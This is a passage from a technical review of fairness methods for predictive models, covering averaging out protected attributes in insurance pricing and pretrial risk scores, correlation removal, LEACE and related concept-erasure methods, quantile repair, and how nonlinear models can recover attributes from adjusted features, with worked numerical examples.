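Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed averaging out for settings where race, gender or age may not be used and people disagree about using correlated variables such as zip codes. They illustrated it with data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a US program that refers unemployed people to job services. The alternative they considered was to ban the contentious variables, which reduces accuracy more. In the example above, banning both A and X would leave only a constant prediction, with an extra error of 3.25 instead of 0.25.

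In a linear model, entering the average of A gives the same result as averaging the predictions across groups, but in other models it doesn't. Suppose a logistic regression gives someone log-odds of −3 if A = 0 and +1 if A = 1, or probabilities of 5% and 73%. If the groups are the same size, the average of the two probabilities is 39%, but setting A to 0.5 gives log-odds of −1 and a probability of 27%.

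Insurers average the predictions. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, start from the "best-estimate price", E[Y | X = x, A = a], which is the expected claim given everything the insurer knows. The "unawareness price" leaves out the attribute, but it equals

E[Y | X = x] = Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] · Pr(A = a | X = x).

The last factor is a guess at the customer's group from the other data. The "discrimination-free price", which Lindholm and colleagues proposed in earlier work, replaces this guess with fixed weights:

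Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] · Pr*(A = a).

The weights Pr* are usually the groups' shares among all customers, though *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) also allows "another socially justified prior". With the usual weights, the pricing formula is again the back-door formula, here for the effect of X on Y. If A is the only confounder, the discrimination-free price is what the average claim would be if the insurer set everyone's X to x.

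Suppose a car insurer may not price by sex. Half of its customers are men, half of all customers drive a lot, and the expected yearly claims in euros are as follows:

| Mileage | Women | Men | Men's share of these drivers | Price omitting sex | Price averaging out sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 150 | 20% | 110 | 125 |
| High | 200 | 300 | 80% | 280 | 250 |

If the insurer omits sex, driving a lot adds 170 to the price, although it adds only 100 to women's expected claims and 150 to men's. Part of the surcharge penalizes people for resembling men. Averaging out sex reduces the surcharge to 125. It also reduces the average difference between men's and women's prices from 102 to 75. Men still pay more because a larger share of them drive a lot.

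However, the averaged prices bring in only 187.50 per customer, while claims average 195, because the men are concentrated in the class where being a man adds the most to claims. A weight of 60% for men would raise the prices to 130 and 260 and close the shortfall. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) treats this weighting, the "pricing distribution", as a separate component alongside the regression. Even when total prices match total claims, the price for each class of customers may not match that class's claims. Lindholm and colleagues list the economic consequences, such as adverse selection, among the questions that need more work.

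Weights between 0 and 1 keep each price between the best estimates for the two groups. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) adjusts the probabilities behind the premium until the premium is insensitive to the attribute. In its numerical example, where men are the riskier group, the premium for the riskiest customers is higher than the best estimate for men.

Lindholm and colleagues also give an example in which a price is free of proxy discrimination, as insurers use the term, and still differs between groups. Expected claims equal a feature X₁, and a second feature X₂ affects only how much claims vary. The attribute has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂. The best estimate, the unawareness price and the discrimination-free price then all equal X₁. Because X₁ correlates with the attribute, this price violates demographic parity. It also violates two other common fairness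 criteria.

They regard this as a problem for the criteria. Under demographic parity, one insurer would have to stop using X₁ while a competitor could keep it, merely because the competitor's customers happened to show no correlation. They incorrectly add that the first insurer could charge only a flat price. The combination 0.9X₁ − 0.1X₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with X₁ and is independent of the attribute, since all the variables are jointly normal and its covariance with the attribute is zero. But a price based on this combination would vary with X₂, which has no bearing on customers' expected claims.

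### Two procedures for pretrial release in New York

Yang and Dobbie tested averaging out, which they call the "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm, on pretrial release decisions. Their other procedure, "minorities-as-whites", fits the model to white defendants only and then applies it to everyone. In terms of the insurance formula, this gives the white group all the weight.

Neither procedure aims to equalize average predictions. Yang and Dobbie illustrate averaging out with 100 hypothetical defendants, where 80% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have a criminal record. Omitting race from the model raises the coefficient on having a record from 0.54 to 0.71. Averaging race out returns the coefficient to 0.54, but the average predicted chance of missing court is still 64% for Black defendants and 37% for white defendants.

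Their real data cover 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The defendants were Black and white men whom judges had released before trial, and 76% were Black. The outcome is whether the defendant missed a court date, which happened in 16% of cases with Black defendants and 10% of cases with white defendants. The inputs resemble those of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score: age, current charges, past convictions and past missed court dates, plus average income in the county of arrest. All correlate with race.

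With the inputs held fixed, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court. Omitting race changed the other coefficients only slightly. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.8 points instead of 2.6, for example, and a charge of drunk driving lowered it by 7.2 points instead of 6.4. Fitting the model only to white defendants changed them much more. Being ten years older then lowered the risk by only 1.2 points, and a property charge, which lowered the risk by 1.3 points in the full model, raised it by 2.6.

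Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk:

| Model | Black share of those released (50% released) | Missed court (50% released) | Black share of those released (70% released) | Missed court (70% released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% | 69.0% | 10.13% |
| Race omitted | 69.5% | 8.38% | 71.8% | 10.20% |
| Race averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% | 72.2% | 10.23% |
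| Fitted to white defendants | 70.3% | 8.42% | 71.8% | 10.29% |

At a release rate of 50%, omitting race raised the Black share of the released group by 5.9 points, and averaging it out added only another 0.9. Most of the correction in these data therefore came from omitting race, although Yang and Dobbie argue that common risk scores produce "substantial" proxy effects. A score unrelated to race would release a group that is 76% Black at any release rate. The remaining shortfall from 76% comes from group differences in the inputs, which averaging out race does not remove.

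They translate the 0.9-point increase into 3,500 more Black defendants released over the five years. They multiplied the increase by all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing, but only half of the defendants would be released, so the figure should be about 1,700. For the same reason, the 76 additional missed appearances they report should be about 38, though the loss in accuracy is tiny either way.

### When the feature itself is biased

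Yang and Dobbie recommend fitting the model to white defendants partly because police bias may have distorted Black defendants' criminal records. A model fitted to accurate records would learn the right weight for a past arrest, but the procedure then applies this weight to the distorted records.

A variation on the first example shows how much this can matter. Let N be a person's past conduct and X = 2A + N their arrest record, where heavier policing has added 2 to the record of everyone in the group A = 1. Suppose the outcome depends only on conduct, so Y = N + e = X − 2A + e. The coefficient on A is now −2 because, when two people from different groups have the same record, the one from the heavily policed group has behaved better.

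| Predictor | Gap in average predictions | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 0 |
| Omitting A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Averaging out A | 2 | 1 |
| Residual feature | 0 | 0 |

Averaging out is worse than deletion here because it removes the coefficient of −2 that compensated for the inflated records without lowering the weight on X, which deletion reduces to 0.5. The residual feature recovers N exactly and is both the fairest and the most accurate choice.

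A negative coefficient on the disadvantaged group is therefore a reason against averaging out. In the New York data, the coefficient was positive when the outcome was a missed court date. But a positive coefficient doesn't prove that the records are sound. If the outcome were rearrest, heavier policing could inflate both the outcome and the records, so the coefficient might not turn negative.

### Sorting variables by why the groups differ

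Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, use both methods in the same model. They sort the inputs into three kinds:

- *Sensitive* variables, such as race and gender, ought not to influence the prediction.
- *Legitimate* variables may differ between groups for benign reasons, and the model may use these differences.
- *Suspect* variables differ between groups because of social restrictions or advantages, so the model may use only differences within groups.

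Johnson and colleagues average out the sensitive variables when all the other inputs are legitimate, and use residuals when all are suspect. Whether a variable is legitimate can depend on the place. They suggest that education might be legitimate in Finland, where children can expect similar schooling wherever they live, but suspect in the United States, where school quality varies widely. They leave it to social science and ethics to decide which variables are legitimate. Pope and Sydnor also sorted variables by whether they were socially acceptable, but Yang and Dobbie declined to, because people disagree about which variables are acceptable and even those that seem acceptable correlate with race.

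Johnson and colleagues show what is at stake with 1,000 invented borrowers. High education is common in one group (300 of 450 people) and rare in the other (100 of 550). The table gives the actual default rates and the predictions:

| Education | Group | Actual default rate | Group omitted | Group averaged out | Residual of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less educated | 50% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 39% |
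| Low | More educated | 40% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 53.5% |
| High | Less educated | 20% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 9% |
| High | More educated | 10% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 23.5% |

Averaging out gives the same prediction to everyone with the same education and leaves a 15-point gap between the groups' average predictions. The residual closes the gap, but at each level of education it gives the higher predicted risk to the group that defaults less often. Johnson and colleagues think this makes sense only if the difference in education results from unequal opportunity. A degree is then more informative about someone from the group in which few people get one. They criticize earlier work for reporting equal group averages without showing what happens to individuals.

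With variables of all three kinds, their procedure has three steps:

1. Regress the outcome on all the variables, and note the coefficients.
2. Regress each suspect variable on the sensitive and legitimate ones, and subtract only the part that the sensitive variables contribute.
3. Predict from the legitimate variables and the corrected suspect ones, using the coefficients from step 1.

Step 2 subtracts less than the full group mean. For example, if education is a legitimate feature and two ethnic groups live in different districts only because their education differs, Step 2 subtracts nothing from the district variable.

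They also use this procedure to correct models whose workings are unknown, by treating the model's output as one more suspect variable. In a test on about 6,500 wine ratings, the "protected attribute" was whether the wine was red or white, and the inputs were ten properties such as acidity and sugar. They biased the training data by adding 1 to the ratings of a random 70% of the white wines, and then tested the predictions on both the altered and the original ratings. The error is the root mean squared error:

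| Model | Gap, white minus red | Error on altered ratings | Error on original ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Linear, color averaged out | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Linear, residuals | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Random forest, uncorrected | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Random forest, color averaged out | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Random forest, residuals | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

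The injected bias had nothing to do with the wines' chemistry, so in the linear regression it raised the coefficient on being white by 0.7 and left the other coefficients almost unchanged. Averaging out discards this coefficient, so it works well against bias from past decisions that uniformly favored one group.

Even so, averaging out did slightly worse than the residuals on the original ratings. White wines scored only 0.24 higher than red ones, although their chemistry predicted a larger advantage, and the coefficient on being white was negative. Averaging out again predicted too large a difference between the groups. Its gap of 0.60 is further from 0.24 than the residuals' gap of zero.

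### Requirements for new cases and evidence from federal supervision

A practical advantage of averaging out over subtracting group means is that it needs the attribute only for the training data. An insurer can estimate the two price lists from a sample of customers who have stated their sex, without asking anyone else. This difference also affects how courts might view the two methods.

Like the back-door formula, averaging out works poorly when some combinations of feature values and group are very rare. If almost no women drive a lot, the women's price for high mileage is an extrapolation. The stronger the relationship between the features and the group, the harder it is to tell from the data how much of the gap comes from A and how much from X.

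In the example with a gap of 3, equalizing the group averages seemed to greatly reduce predictive accuracy, but the actual loss depends on how much of the variation in scores lies between groups. In *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism* (2020), Skeem and Lowenkamp compared three ways of handling race when predicting arrest for a violent crime, using a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. The correlation between the risk score and race ranged from 0.00 to 0.21, depending on the method, but the AUC was always 0.71 or 0.72.

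A correlation of 0.21 means race accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the scores (0.21² = 0.044), so removing it loses little information that could help with prediction. Matching probably also narrowed the difference between the groups, so removing race might reduce accuracy more among all people under supervision.

The choice of method had more effect on the kinds of errors the scores made. Skeem and Lowenkamp found that giving the algorithm access to race, instead of omitting it or "blinding" its effects, could produce the best calibration and the smallest imbalance in error rates between Black and white people.

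## Correlation removal, linear erasure and distribution matching

Subtracting a conditional mean is one of several ways to weaken the statistical link between features and a protected attribute. Some methods remove only the linear part of that link, while others make whole distributions match across groups. The methods also differ in whether the modeller must know each new person's group.

### Removing linear correlation

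Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for fair machine learning, includes a tool named CorrelationRemover. It regresses each feature on the protected attribute and replaces the feature with

X′ = X − b(A − E[A]),

where b is the slope of the regression. This is the residual plus a constant, so each feature keeps its overall average. With several attributes, the tool fits a joint regression. It drops the attribute columns at the end but needs them to compute X′, so the lender would have to know every new applicant's group.

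If A takes only two values, the regression fits both group averages exactly, so this is the same as subtracting group means, up to a constant. For the lender, b = 4.4 − 9.6 = −5.2 and E[A] = 0.5, so the tool subtracts 2.6 from savings in the group A = 0 and adds 2.6 in the group A = 1. The result is the adjusted feature plus the overall average of 7.

With more than two groups, the modeller has to supply a 0/1 column for every group but one, so that the regression can fit each group's average. Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide demonstrates the tool on hospital records of diabetes patients, using only the column that marks African American patients. This gives African American patients the same averages as all other patients combined, but the averages of Asian and Hispanic patients, for example, can still differ.

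The parameter α mixes the new feature X′ with the old feature X to give αX′ + (1 − α)X. This leaves a fraction 1 − α of the gap between the groups, so with α = 0.5 the lender's gap would be 2.6.

Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, start from the same residuals, U. A linear prediction from U alone has almost no correlation with the attribute in a large sample, but it loses whatever accuracy the group differences provided. They therefore put the attribute back under a limit. With all variables centered, the prediction is R = w_A A + w_U U, and the attribute may explain at most a share ε of its variance:

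w_A² Var(A) / (w_A² Var(A) + w_U² Var(U)) ≤ ε.

Setting ε = 0 leaves only the residuals, and ε = 1 gives an ordinary regression. Lin and Booth's limit on their estimated class probabilities has the same form. The weights that satisfy this kind of limit don't form a convex set, which often makes the best weights hard to find, but Komiyama and colleagues convert the problem into a convex one with the same solution.

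Limiting the attribute's share of the variance can exaggerate differences within each group. In the earlier example with X = 2A + N and Y = X + A + e, the full model predicts 3A + N. For ε = 0.1, the most accurate prediction allowed is 0.9A + 1.35N, plus a constant. The gap between the groups falls from 3 to 0.9, but the differences within each group are now 35% too large, because increasing them also reduces the attribute's share.

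### When zero correlation removes nothing

Correlation removal and mean subtraction give different results when the attribute takes many values and its relation to the feature is curved. Suppose the attribute is age, ages are distributed symmetrically around 50, and the feature is

X = (age − 50)².

The covariance of X with age is E[(age − 50)³], which is zero because the positive values above age 50 cancel the negative values below it. The regression slope is therefore zero, and CorrelationRemover leaves X unchanged. Yet the average of X is 900 at age 20, 0 at age 50 and 900 at age 80. A rule that accepts everyone with X below 100 would accept only people between 40 and 60.

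Subtracting E[X | age] would set the feature to zero for everyone, since X depends only on age. If X also had a noise term, the noise would remain.

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) describe conditions of this kind as a more limited form of independence. Fairlearn's guide also warns that a lack of correlation doesn't rule out other relationships, and recommends the tool mainly for linear models. But in the age example, the problem remains even with a linear model, because the linear score −X strongly favors the middle-aged.

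The modeller can fix this by adding a column for (age − 50)² to the regression, if they know the shape of the curve. Using age bands doesn't require knowing the shape, but it leaves the variation within each band. For example, X still falls from 900 at age 20 to 441 at age 29. Komiyama and colleagues mention deals that favor people in the middle of the age range as a reason to extend their method to nonlinear relationships.

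### Limiting the covariance of a prediction

Instead of changing the features, a modeller can restrict the score. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, train a classifier whose decision depends on the sign of a score R, and minimize its error subject to

|Cov(A, R)| ≤ c.

With two groups, the covariance is p₀p₁ times the gap in average scores, so limiting the covariance to c caps the gap at c / (p₀p₁). The classifier requires the attribute for fitting but not for prediction.

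They would prefer to control acceptance rates directly, as the four-fifths rule does. But that makes the fitting problem non-convex, and small changes in the weights don't affect the rates unless they move someone across the decision boundary. The covariance has neither problem. For employers who can't give up much accuracy, they also offer a version that makes the covariance as small as possible while keeping the classifier's loss within a factor 1 + γ of the minimum.

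The covariance is an imperfect substitute for acceptance rates. Equal rates don't guarantee a covariance near zero, although Zafar and colleagues state that they do in large samples. Suppose half of one group scores −1 and half +1, while half of the other scores −1 and half +9. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, but their average scores are 0 and 4, so the covariance isn't zero. Zero covariance doesn't guarantee equal rates either, as the college's cutoff on adjusted test scores showed.

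A classifier that doesn't take the attribute as an input can give both groups the same average score only if its weights are restricted. Suppose the group A = 1 averages 2 less in savings and 1 less in income. With c = 0, the weights have to satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 0, so a positive weight on savings requires a negative weight twice as large on income. If savings were the only feature, its weight would have to be zero. A lender who subtracts group means from the features can choose any weights and still get equal averages.

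### LEACE and linear guardedness

Zafar and colleagues' constraint applies to one classifier. Someone who wants to share data with many users needs a guarantee that covers every linear score they might fit. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

- Every group has the same average of every feature.
- Every feature has zero covariance with membership in every group.
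- Every linear score has the same average in every group.
- No linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

The last condition is linear guardedness. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of several guesses is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error and the loss used in logistic regression are both convex.

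Equal averages imply guardedness because, with a convex loss, replacing each person's prediction with their group's average prediction can't raise the expected loss. For a linear predictor, a group's average prediction is the prediction at the group's average features. If all groups have the same average features, everyone then gets the same prediction, so a constant does at least as well as the original predictor. Conversely, if the averages differ, a logistic regression can lower its loss by putting some weight on the features whose averages differ.

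The restriction to convex losses matters because the share of correct guesses isn't a convex loss. In the college example, both groups' adjusted scores average zero, but if the groups are equally large, guessing "group 0" for scores of at least +8 and "group 1" otherwise is still right 58% of the time.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the smallest linear change to the features that produces guardedness, where "linear" allows for adding a constant. Its formula is

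r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]).

The matrix W rescales and mixes the features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The matrix Q then picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses W. For two groups, and features that aren't redundant, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ·g(x), where g(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X]) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Here δ lists the gaps between the groups' average features, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The number g(x) is a linear guess of the person's group, scaled so that its average differs by 1 between the groups. Subtracting δ·g(x) therefore removes all of these gaps. Because g(x) depends only on the person's features, LEACE doesn't need the attribute for new people.

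### What knowing the attribute adds

If the attribute is available for everyone, the true group can replace the guess. Belrose and colleagues' Oracle LEACE theorem shows that the closest features to X with zero covariance with A are

X′ = X − Σ_XA Σ_AA⁺ (A − E[A]).

This is the residual from a regression of X on A, plus a constant. For two groups it equals X − δ(A − E[A]), which is the adjusted feature plus the overall average. *FairProp* gives the same solution for group averages. The theorem also covers numerical attributes such as age. The solution does not depend on how much weight the modeller gives to changes in different features.

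The proof treats each feature separately. If we think of random variables as vectors, with zero covariance corresponding to a right angle, the variable closest to X among those at right angles to A is the projection of X onto them, which is the residual from regressing X on A.

The two methods differ most when there are few features. If savings are the lender's only feature, LEACE replaces everyone's savings with the overall average of 7, while mean subtraction keeps all differences within groups. LEACE also replaces every feature with its average whenever the attribute has as many independent parts as there are features. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example with four features in which LEACE erases everything, although some of the covariances are small.

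With two features, LEACE erases one direction. Suppose savings and income both average 2 less in the group A = 1, and within each group they are independent with variance 1. Let s and i be an applicant's savings and income, measured from the overall averages. LEACE then replaces them with (s − i)/2 and (i − s)/2. An applicant with s = 3 and i = 1 becomes indistinguishable from one with s = 1 and i = −1, who has less of both. If repayment depends on the sum of savings and income within each group, LEACE removes all the useful information, which mean subtraction would keep.

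In general, the average squared change is 1/S times as large with LEACE as with mean subtraction, where S is the share of the variance in group membership that the features explain linearly. In this example S = 2/3, so the change is 1.5 times as large. Hounzinhin and colleagues' formula for the loss from requiring equal average predictions contains the same factor.

Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so losing one usually costs little. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, which they converted into embeddings with the language model BERT. A classifier then predicted each person's profession:

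| | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The true positive rate is the share of people in a profession, such as nurses, whom the classifier correctly identifies, and the gap is the root mean square, over all professions, of the difference in this rate between men and women. LEACE cut the gap by more than half, but refitting the classifier undid most of the improvement. LEACE equalizes the average embeddings of all men and all women, but the embeddings of male and female nurses can still differ.

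### Equal averages overall or among people with the same outcome

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that these two aims usually conflict. The argument is short. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average features of people with outcomes Y = 1 and Y = 0, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of the groups A = 1 and A = 0 with Y = 1. If the groups have equal averages within each outcome, the gap in their overall averages is

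(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

This is zero only if the outcome is equally common in both groups, or if the average features no longer differ between the outcomes. In the second case, no linear model can predict the outcome. The argument holds however the modeller edited the features, so it applies to mean subtraction too. If the groups repay at different rates and the adjusted features still predict repayment linearly, then the average adjusted features will differ by group among people who repay, people who default, or both.

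He and colleagues study hospitals that share embeddings of chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung. They want to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After LEACE, chest-tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They propose TC-LEACE, which equalizes the averages within each diagnosis instead. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear models lost under LEACE, with about as much leakage within each diagnosis as LEACE. The diagnosis still reveals something about the tube, which the researchers accept because the data is shared to predict the diagnosis.

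The right version for a lender depends on whether the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. If the records of who repaid are biased, equalizing averages among people recorded as having repaid would carry over that bias.

### Protecting the information that predicts the outcome

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep LEACE's guarantee for the whole population but add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE, chooses a matrix M such that

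MΣ_XA = 0 and MΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

The first equation removes all covariance with the attribute, and the second preserves each feature's covariance with the outcome. They contradict each other if Σ_XY is a multiple of Σ_XA. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives both LEACE and SPLINCE from one framework, and notes that preserving only the overall size of the covariance with the outcome is a weaker condition.

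In the example with savings and income, suppose repayment covaries with savings but not with income. SPLINCE can then replace savings with s − i and income with 0. If an existing model scores applicants by savings alone, its scores keep their full covariance with repayment, while LEACE would halve it.

But both methods leave only s − i. A linear model that the lender refits without regularization (a penalty on large weights) therefore makes the same predictions from either version. Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so SPLINCE helps mainly when the modeller keeps the old model or uses regularization.

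Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, let the modeller decide how much to remove. They look for directions in the data that help predict the outcome, the attribute, or both. They first leave out the directions that predict both, then add them back one at a time, which can only improve the best possible prediction. In one version, they pick the fairest model that keeps at least 95% of the original accuracy.

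They also state that predictions made without the shared directions are independent of the attribute. This requires the remaining directions to be independent of the removed ones, not just perpendicular to them. For example, suppose X₁ is independent of A and X₂ = X₁ + A. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals A. Removing that direction leaves the perpendicular one, X₁ + X₂ = 2X₁ + A, which still depends on A.

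A linear projection often cannot be made fully independent of a protected attribute. In *Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine two kinds of brain scan to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. They first seek projections that are independent of the patient's sex or another attribute, but because such projections may not exist, they require only zero covariance.

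### Matching whole distributions

Methods that may treat each group differently can go further. A quantile is a value's position in a distribution. For example, a score at the 79th percentile of its group is higher than 79% of the scores in that group. Quantile repair, which Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015, gives people at the same quantile of their respective groups the same value:

X̃ = F̃⁻¹(F_a(X)).

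The function F_a turns the value into a quantile within the group A = a, and F̃⁻¹ turns this quantile into a value on a common scale. Johndrow and Lum (2017) report in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* that Feldman and colleagues use the median of the groups' values at each quantile. With two groups, we can take the midpoint of the two values.

In the college example, test scores have mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in group 0, and mean 40 and standard deviation 5 in group 1. The repaired scores have mean 45 and standard deviation 7.5 in both. A score of 58 in group 0 and a score of 44 in group 1 are both 0.8 standard deviations above their group's mean, so both become 51. If the college admits everyone with a repaired score of at least 51, it admits 21.2% of each group. After mean subtraction, a cutoff that admitted 21.2% of group 0 admitted only 5.5% of group 1. Quantile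 repair makes the rates equal at every cutoff, even when the scores aren't normally distributed.

The scores can also be partially repaired. The software library skfair does this by mixing the original and repaired scores as (1 − λ)X + λX̃. With λ = 0.5, the group means would be 47.5 and 42.5, and a cutoff of 55 would admit 19.6% of group 0 and 2.3% of group 1.

Johndrow and Lum point out three limitations of quantile repair:

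- Each group needs enough people to estimate its whole distribution, not just its mean.
- A yes-or-no feature can't change in a useful way, because everyone with "yes" gets one value and everyone with "no" gets another.
- The method repairs each feature separately, so combinations of features can still differ between groups.

As an example of the last problem, suppose two features are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, but their correlation is +0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. Quantile repair changes neither feature. But the sum of the features has variance 3 in the first group and 1 in the second, so a cutoff of 2 on the sum accepts 12.4% of the first group and 2.3% of the second.

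### Johndrow and Lum's chained adjustment

To deal with combinations, Johndrow and Lum adjust the features in sequence:

X̃₁ = F̃₁⁻¹(F₁(X₁ | A))

X̃₂ = F̃₂⁻¹(F₂(X₂ | A, X̃₁))

and so on, where each step conditions on the attribute and on all features adjusted so far. The second adjusted feature measures how high X₂ is compared with people of the same group who have the same X̃₁. If the estimated distributions are correct, the adjusted features are jointly independent of the attribute, and so is any prediction from them, including that of a neural network. For F̃, Johndrow and Lum suggest the feature's distribution in the whole population. The choice doesn't matter to decision trees, which use only the order of the values.

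Johndrow and Lum use random numbers to adjust yes-or-no features and counts. Suppose 20% of one group and 40% of an equally large group have a juvenile record, so the overall share is 30%. The adjustment turns one in eight "no" entries into "yes" in the first group and one in four "yes" entries into "no" in the second, so both groups then have 30%. Because each person's adjusted data are partly random, Johndrow and Lum average the predictions over many randomly adjusted datasets and suggest using 50.

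They applied the method to the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether someone would be rearrested within two years. The features were age, number of prior offenses, three counts of juvenile charges, and sex. They chose a separate model for each conditional distribution, because a poor model would leave information about race in the data.

A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on the unadjusted data without race predicted much higher risks for African American defendants than for others. After the adjustment, the distributions of predicted risk were nearly identical across races. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the commercial COMPAS score.

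The next table shows the results of flagging everyone to whom they assigned a predicted risk above 50%. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of people without a rearrest who were flagged, and "flags confirmed" is the share of flagged people whom the police later rearrested.

| | Wrongly flagged, before | Wrongly flagged, after | Flags confirmed, before | Flags confirmed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24% | 18% | 71% | 75% |
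| Caucasian | 13% | 22% | 67% | 63% |
| Hispanic | 12% | 19% | 66% | 65% |

The adjustment brought the rates of wrongful flags closer together, and African American defendants went from the highest rate to the lowest. It also widened the differences in the share of flags that were confirmed. If rearrest measured reoffending equally well for everyone, the figures of 75% and 63% would suggest that the adjusted model underestimates the risk of African American defendants relative to Caucasian ones.

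Johndrow and Lum reject that premise. They cite evidence that the police arrest African American drug users at several times the rate of Caucasian ones, although the two groups use drugs about equally often. Since nobody knows how much of the difference in rearrests comes from policing, they propose assuming that risk has the same distribution in every race until there is evidence otherwise. This is a reasonable default for drug offenses, but it's harder to defend for crimes where arrests track offending more closely. The method also implicitly treats rearrest as an unbiased measure within each race.

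A court could get equal rates more simply by flagging the same percentage of each group. Johndrow and Lum reply that several organizations can use the same adjusted data, and all their models will meet the criterion. Their method also works for a numerical attribute such as parental income, where flagging a fixed percentage of each group would require dividing people into arbitrary income bands.

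### Comparing the guarantees

The table assumes that the modeller knows the true averages, covariances and distributions. If the modeller estimates them from a sample, the guarantees hold only approximately for new people.

| Method | Formula or condition | Guarantee | Needs the attribute for new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | X − E[X \| A] | Equal group averages of every feature and linear score | Yes |
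| Correlation removal | X − b(A − E[A]) | Zero correlation (equal averages if there are two groups) | Yes |
| Covariance limit | \|Cov(A, R)\| ≤ c | Limited gap in one model's average scores | No |
| LEACE | x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]) | Equal group averages of every feature and linear score | No |
| SPLINCE | MΣ_XA = 0, MΣ_XY = Σ_XY | As LEACE, with unchanged covariance with the outcome | No |
| Quantile repair | F̃⁻¹(F_a(X)) | Same distribution of each continuous feature | Yes |
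| Chained adjustment | F̃ⱼ⁻¹(Fⱼ(Xⱼ \| A, X̃₁, …, X̃ⱼ₋₁)) | Same joint distribution of all features | Yes |

None of these guarantees is causal. Each method uses only the joint distribution of the recorded variables, so it can reverse a proxy's influence instead of removing it, as subtracting the observed mean did for the lender's postcode.

Matching whole distributions doesn't solve this problem, because a confounder can make a feature statistically independent of a variable that influences it. In the linear example with P := A + N_P and X := A + 0.5P + N_X, the feature X − P is fully independent of P, because all the variables are jointly normal, yet raising P by 1 still lowers X − P by 0.5. Belrose and colleagues motivate erasure partly by describing causal dependence as a special kind of statistical dependence. If that were right, removing all statistical dependence would remove any causal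 influence, but in this example the influence remains.

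## What nonlinear models recover from adjusted features

Subtracting group means gives every linear score the same average in each group. Many lenders fit decision trees or neural networks instead, and the subtraction can make the protected attribute easier for these models to recover than it was from the raw data.

Suppose the lender records whether each applicant owns a car, as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the two groups are equally large. In group 0, 60% own a car, and in group 1, 40% do. From this feature alone, the best guess of a person's group is right 60% of the time. The lender then subtracts 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1:

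| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a car | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Doesn't own a car | −0.6 | −0.4 |

All four values are different, so each one reveals the group. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of cutoffs, can identify everyone's group with three cutoffs (−0.5, 0 and 0.5). A logistic regression fitted to the same column gives everyone a 50% chance of being in each group, because the two groups have equal averages.

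The size of the original gap hardly matters. If 50.1% of one group and 49.9% of the other own a car, the subtraction still produces four different values, one for each combination of group and car ownership. Averages estimated from a sample nearly always differ a little by chance, so the adjusted value can reveal a person's group even when the original feature is unrelated to it. This also applies to new applicants, because the lender subtracts the same stored averages from their data.

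Any feature recorded in whole numbers has this problem. If the lender rounds savings to whole thousands and subtracts the group averages of 9.6 and 4.4, the adjusted values are −0.6, 0.4, 1.4 and so on in group 0, and −0.4, 0.6, 1.6 and so on in group 1. No value occurs in both groups, so a tree can identify the group and in effect add the average back, which gives it both the original savings and the group. If the lender had deleted the group column instead, the tree would have had only the savings.

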